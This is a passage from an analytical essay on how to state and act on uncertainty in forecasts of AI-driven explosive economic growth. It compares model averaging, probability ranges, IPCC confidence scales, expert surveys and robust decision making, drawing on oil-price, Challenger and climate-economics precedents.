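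Comparing AI with past cases doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on which cases count as similar. Yudkowsky called this problem "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. If forecasts of AI takeoff belong with past predictions that a new world was about to arrive, the success rate is close to zero. Hanson groups AI with the great transitions in growth, such as farming and industry, and on that view another transition would be no surprise.

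Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability either. If a person treats every growth rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, growth above 30 percent has a probability of 70 percent. If they instead treat each tenfold step between 0.3 and 300 percent as equally likely, the probability is one third. Neither assumption reflects more ignorance than the other, and both make explosive growth far more likely than most economists would accept. Davidson's ignorance story is therefore useful for ruling out extreme confidence, but any particular probability has to be based on something other than ignorance.

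The weight should also depend on what a model is used for. Potlogea and Ho write that GATE was designed for broad qualitative insights, not precise numbers. The models are most useful for working out what would have to be true for growth to explode, such as an r above 1, cheap AI workers or no permanent bottleneck, because researchers can measure those things. The claim that nearly full automation would raise growth well above 3 percent deserves moderate weight because it holds in many models, although they share assumptions. A forecast of the year in which growth passes 30 percent deserves very little weight, because it changes by decades when the forecaster chooses a different but equally defensible equation.

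## Ways of stating the uncertainty

Someone who gives the forecast dates little weight may still have to act before anyone knows whether a takeoff is coming. Statisticians, economists and climate scientists have developed several ways to report a forecast whose equations may be wrong. The main difficulty with all of them is that nobody knows how likely an event is if every model considered is wrong. The methods differ in how clearly they show this and in how much they help with a decision.

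### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula for catastrophic risks. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening given such a flaw, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

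An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low because the physics of his time did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. For calculations, Ord and colleagues think one error per thousand simple steps is a reasonable estimate. Even small error rates add up over a long argument. One safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of disaster was below two in a billion. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3 percent. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap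 in the argument and repaired it.

The formula is most useful for correcting extreme probabilities. Roodman's model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that world output never explodes. If the model has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and output then has a 50 percent chance of never exploding, the probability rises to about 5 percent. The same reasoning applies to projections that treat 30 percent growth as practically impossible.

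Ord and colleagues expect the correction for a possibly unsound argument to be negligible at moderate probabilities, but only when the argument is very probably sound. The arguments behind takeoff forecasts are much shakier. Suppose, for illustration, that semi-endogenous theory has a 70 percent chance of holding in an automated economy, that the power law has a 50 percent chance of being an adequate model if it does, and that the code has a 95 percent chance of being free of serious mistakes. The whole argument then has a 33 percent chance of being sound. If a sound argument implies a 75 percent chance of explosive growth, the overall chance is 28 percent if an unsound argument would leave it at 5 percent, and 58 percent if it would leave it at 50 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on the chance of explosive growth if the argument is unsound, which Ord and colleagues call the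 hardest term to estimate.

### Averaging several models

Model averaging replaces part of "not A" with particular alternatives. The forecaster gives each model a weight for how far they trust it and adds up the weighted forecasts. This example uses invented numbers:

| | Weight | Probability of explosive growth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion model | 0.4 | 75% | 30 points |
| Bottleneck model | 0.4 | 5% | 2 points |
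| Neither is right | 0.2 | 20% (assumed) | 4 points |
| Total | 1 | | 36% |

The 20 percent in the third row is a guess. Lowering it to 2 percent brings the total to about 32 percent, and raising it to 50 percent brings it to 42. Changing the weights has a larger effect. Moving 0.2 of weight from the bottleneck model to the explosion model brings the total to 50 percent, and moving it the other way brings it to 22. Tadepalli's 49 percent for a software intelligence explosion would be the probability in only one row of such a table, because every simulation run used the same equations.

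The average also hides the disagreement, since neither model gives a figure near 36 percent. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, therefore recommends showing readers each model's forecast and weight along with the average. He also splits the variance of the averaged forecast into a part that comes from not knowing which model is right and a part that would remain if we did know. In the example, the first part is 45 percent of the variance.

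Draper's main example shows what happens when forecasters leave out such uncertainty. In 1980, 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford ran ten leading models of the oil price under 12 scenarios. In the middle scenario, the ten forecasts for 1986 averaged $39 a barrel, with a 90 percent range of $27 to $51, but the actual price that year was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies invested $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

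Draper repeated the exercise with all 12 scenarios and an allowance for each model's own errors. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile widened to between $20 and $92. Investors who saw it would have hedged more, but the real outcome, $13, was still slightly below the 1st percentile. Draper accepts that averaging cannot protect against something totally unexpected. He considers setting aside some weight for "other", as the third row of the table does, but concludes that there is no way to determine how much to set aside or what to predict for it.

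### Why past data cannot set the weights

Calculating the weights would be better than choosing them. The standard Bayesian method multiplies each model's initial weight by the probability that the model gave to the data, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This works when one of the models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that when none of the models is true, all the weight goes to the one closest to the truth as data accumulate, however wrong that model is.

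Suppose an event happens half the time, and one model always gives it a 40 percent chance while another always gives it 65 percent. After 200 trials in which the event happened 100 times, the Bayesian weights are 99.5 percent for the first model and 0.5 percent for the second. The combined forecast is therefore almost exactly 40 percent, although weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have given the correct 50 percent. The 99.5 percent weight means only that the first model is better than the second, but a forecaster might take it as near-certainty that the first model is true.

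Bayesian weights also depend on choices that hardly affect a model's own forecast. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a parameter almost certainly lies between −1 and 1. If the modeller widens the starting range from about ±10 to about ±100, the estimate stays the same, but the model's weight falls to about a tenth of what it was. If this happened to the explosion model in the table, the total would fall from 36 percent to 14.

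Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that would have best predicted observations left out of the fitting. In the example with two wrong models, it would find the weights of 0.6 and 0.4. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes it for statistical models written by a language model, since there is no reason to expect the true one among them. But stacking needs past outcomes of the kind being forecast. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, used averaging to compare two operations for a weakened abdominal artery. Hospitals regularly see the results of such operations, but nobody has seen an AI takeoff. Stacking on past GDP would favor the models that best describe growth of 2 or 3 percent, which are not necessarily the best at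 forecasting a takeoff.

Draper's second case shows why a good fit to ordinary conditions is not enough. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers debated whether cold would damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The forecast was 31°F, and no earlier shuttle had launched below 53°F. Draper fitted six models to the 23 earlier flights. Five of them, all including a temperature effect, were almost indistinguishable over the observed range, but at 31°F their average estimates of the chance of damage to a given seal ran from 54 to 97 percent. Growth models require a longer extrapolation, from growth of 3 percent a year to 30 percent.

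### Ranges of probabilities

The economist Charles Manski criticises "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American legislation. In 2010 it predicted that health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which two studies have different exact results because each relies on its own strong assumptions. The productivity gains of 0.66 percent and 6.8 percent, calculated with the same formula, are a fair example.

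Manski would start from the weakest assumptions and show how each stronger one narrows the answer. For the invented table, this gives:

| Assumptions | Probability of explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Each model's weight is between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing is known about the third row | 24–64% |
| The weights are exactly 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and nothing is known about the third row | 32–52% |
| The probability in the third row is also between 2 and 50% | 32–42% |
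| The probability in the third row is exactly 20% | 36% |

A reader who doubts an assumption can stop at the line above it. Stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

The method still requires guesswork to set the ends of the range. Someone has to justify allowing a weight of 0.3 but not 0.1. The range also doesn't account for possible errors in the models' figures of 75 and 5 percent. Readers may treat the middle of the range as the real forecast, although the method gives no reason to think the middle is more likely than the ends.

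### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

A probability of 50 percent can mean that someone knows a coin is fair or that they have no idea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, tries to distinguish these cases. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

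Authors may be more precise when they know more. If they know only the direction of an effect, they should give a level of confidence where possible, but not a probability. They should give a likelihood for an event only if they have high confidence in that likelihood. If they poorly understand a quantity that could be positive or negative, they should describe the evidence and the conditions for each sign.

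That last rule fits forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1, so a report following the IPCC's rules would describe what would make r higher or lower than 1 without giving a probability. It could perhaps express medium confidence that nearly full automation would raise growth well above 3 percent, but it would not give a date. Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend judging causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. Davidson does this by giving one probability for highly capable AI and another for explosive growth if such AI arrives.

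They warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, and that groups converge on a shared view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each member write down their own estimates before the group discusses them. This would also help AI forecasters, many of whom know one another's models well.

The scales have not worked smoothly in practice. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* notes that a summary for policymakers used the terms without their numbers, although readers translate such words into widely different probabilities. According to *Confident, likely, or both*, critics found that authors applied the rules inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales were unclear. Using the scales for AI raises a more basic problem. Under the rules, assessment authors give no number where knowledge is poor, so a government that has to set a budget will supply its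 own, probably with less thought.

### The precedent of climate economics

Climate economists have argued for decades about similar models, called integrated assessment models. These combine an economy with a simple climate to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. William Nordhaus's model implied a cost of around $20 a ton or less, while Nicholas Stern's review for the British government implied more than $200. Much of the gap came from how heavily each discounted harm to future generations, which is largely an ethical choice. In a 2013 article, the economist Robert Pindyck concluded that we can learn "very little" about policy from these models. His harshest criticism was that modellers had made up the equation that turns warming into economic losses, with neither theory nor data to support it at high temperatures.

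In a 2012 paper, Martin Weitzman, who also developed the theory of recombinant growth, showed how much depends on that equation. He compared a standard one, in which losses depend on the square of the temperature increase, with a version that has one extra term:

| Warming | Output lost, standard equation | Output lost with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
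| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

Under modern conditions, no economy has experienced even what the first row describes, so no data could show which column is right. The same problem arises in choosing between the power law and its alternatives in takeoff models.

The US government used model averaging anyway. In 2010 it gave equal weight to three integrated models and published four values for the social cost of carbon, from about $5 to $65 a ton. Three of these were averages at different discount rates. The fourth was the 95th percentile of the results, which showed the possible cost of a bad outcome. Publishing several values was better than publishing one. But all three models relied on the kind of loss equations Pindyck criticised, so averaging them could not correct the fault they shared.

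Weitzman's best-known argument is about fat-tailed curves, in which probability falls much more slowly toward the extremes than it does in a bell curve. He showed that even if a quantity follows a bell curve, someone who has to estimate its spread from few observations should use a fat-tailed curve to predict it.

The chance of extreme growth implied by a set of forecasts depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to them. With a bell curve, the expert forecasts that Christensen and colleagues combined imply a 0.7 percent chance that growth to 2100 averages more than 4.8 percent a year, enough for a decade of explosive growth. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, puts the chance at 2.6 percent, though it has the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and fits the experts' answers equally well. The chance of an average above 10 percent is about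 one in three trillion with the bell curve and one in 700 with the t distribution.

Weitzman combined fat tails with a common assumption that the harm from losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero. The expected harm from climate change then becomes infinite, which seems to justify almost any expense to prevent it. Nordhaus replied that the result depends on this assumption, because the expected harm is finite if the harm has a limit. An infinite average is as unhelpful here as it was for the waiting time until a singularity, because it can't be used to rank policies. Weitzman's argument is still a good reason to report the tails of a forecast and to be suspicious of very small probabilities.

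### Asking experts

Expert surveys let each person combine the models, history and anything else they know, which avoids having to choose one model. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours on average.

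The survey separated how fast AI will improve from how that would affect the economy. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave an average of 39 percent to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate and 14 percent to rapid. All participants then forecast the economy, overall and for each scenario.

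| Annual US growth, 2045–2049 | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Every group's 90th-percentile growth forecast is far below 30 percent, even for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. In their written answers, the economists mention slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

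Because of this design, Karger and colleagues could also measure what the economists disagreed about. For growth up to 2030, about 79 percent of the total variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen at a given pace of AI progress. Disagreement over the effects of AI accounted for another 16 percent, and disagreement over how fast AI would improve for only 0.3 percent. Some of the 16 percent may be disagreement about what AI will be able to do, since two people can imagine different machines when they read the same description. Even so, better forecasts of AI capability would probably not bring economists much closer together on growth. Participants in a separate panel in February 2026 considered rapid progress more likely than those in the main survey did, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

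The extremes depend on how one combines the answers. The economists' upper figure of 7.0 percent in the table is the median of their individual 90th percentiles. When Karger and colleagues instead merged the individual distributions into one, which counts disagreement between economists as uncertainty too, the 90th percentile was 8.4 percent.

The survey does not provide independent evidence about a takeoff, because nobody in it has experience of a fully automated economy. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that tournaments could score within a few years. Karger and colleagues add that participants may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. They contacted 4,866 people, and the final sample included 121 experts. The survey is good evidence that informed people doubt explosive growth, but whether they are right depends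 on the same untested assumptions as the models.

### Policies that work under several models

Scenarios describe several futures in detail without assigning them probabilities. Korinek and colleagues, for example, wrote three for the American economy. Scenarios let a planner check what a plan would require in each future, but readers may pick one and treat it as the forecast. The Stanford oil group warned readers not to do this with its middle scenario, and one of its other scenarios turned out to resemble what happened.

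Robust decision making uses scenarios to test policies. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed policy and run it through very many simulated futures, using different equations as well as different numbers. They look for the futures in which it fails badly, change the policy to deal with them and test it again. They aim for a policy that does acceptably in nearly all the futures, even if it is the best in none. Such policies are often adaptive, with early steps that the planner strengthens or drops as evidence comes in. Li and colleagues' proposal is adaptive in this sense, because it ties preparations to the current doubling time of AI software instead of a calendar date.

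An example, again with invented numbers, shows how this can work when people disagree about the odds. The costs include the preparation and the damage the preparation fails to prevent.

| Preparation | Cost if growth explodes | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Modest | 40 | 5 |
| Full | 30 | 25 |

Analysts often compare policies by regret, which is how much more a policy costs than the best policy for the future that occurs. The largest regret is 70 with no preparation, 25 with full preparation and 10 with modest preparation, so modest preparation is the most robust choice. It also has the lowest expected cost if the probability of explosive growth is between about 8 and 67 percent. The weakest assumptions in the earlier table give a range of 24 to 64 percent, which falls within those limits, so people at opposite ends of that range could agree on modest preparation.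 Similarly, in the Challenger case, all the models that fitted the flight record well implied that launching at 31°F was too dangerous.

The survey by Karger and colleagues offers a rough test of whether a real policy, paid retraining for displaced workers, is useful across different AI futures. Its economists expected retraining to raise growth to 2030 by 0.1 percentage points in their overall forecast and by 0.2 points if AI progress was rapid. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to rise by 0.5 points and 1 point respectively. Retraining therefore looked useful in both cases, and 72 percent of the economists supported it. However, several doubted that such measures could keep up with rapid automation. If those doubts are right, a policy that looks robust on the median forecasts could fail when automation is rapid and people need it most.

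Robust decision making still depends on judgment. Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable and how bad each failure would be, and analysts can test a policy only in futures they have thought to simulate. Regret also depends on which policies are compared, because adding one can change which of the others looks best.

### What a reader who must act learns

| Method | What it tells someone who must act | What they must still supply |
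|---|---|---|
| Sound-argument formula | Whether an extreme probability is believable | The probability if the argument fails |
| Model averaging | One number to use in a cost calculation | Weights that past data cannot settle |
| Probability range | Whether a decision depends on the disputed assumptions | A rule for choosing when it does |
| Likelihood and confidence scales | Which claims have good evidence behind them | A number, where the evidence is poor |
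| Expert survey | What informed people expect, and why they differ | A view on whether the experts are right |
| Scenarios | What a plan would require in each future | How seriously to take each one |
| Robust decision making | Which policies avoid the worst failures | The costs, and a standard for what is acceptable |

The most useful approach for AI takeoff is to give a probability range and test policies against it, because the range shows whether the uncertainty matters for the decision. Some decisions do need a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on judging the risks of AI, argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is itself a choice. In the example with three levels of preparation, a government can decide whether to prepare at all without an exact number. It would need more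 evidence to move from modest to full preparation, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 67 percent. Evidence about which model is right would help most, because even complete trust in the explosion model would put the probability at only 75 percent.
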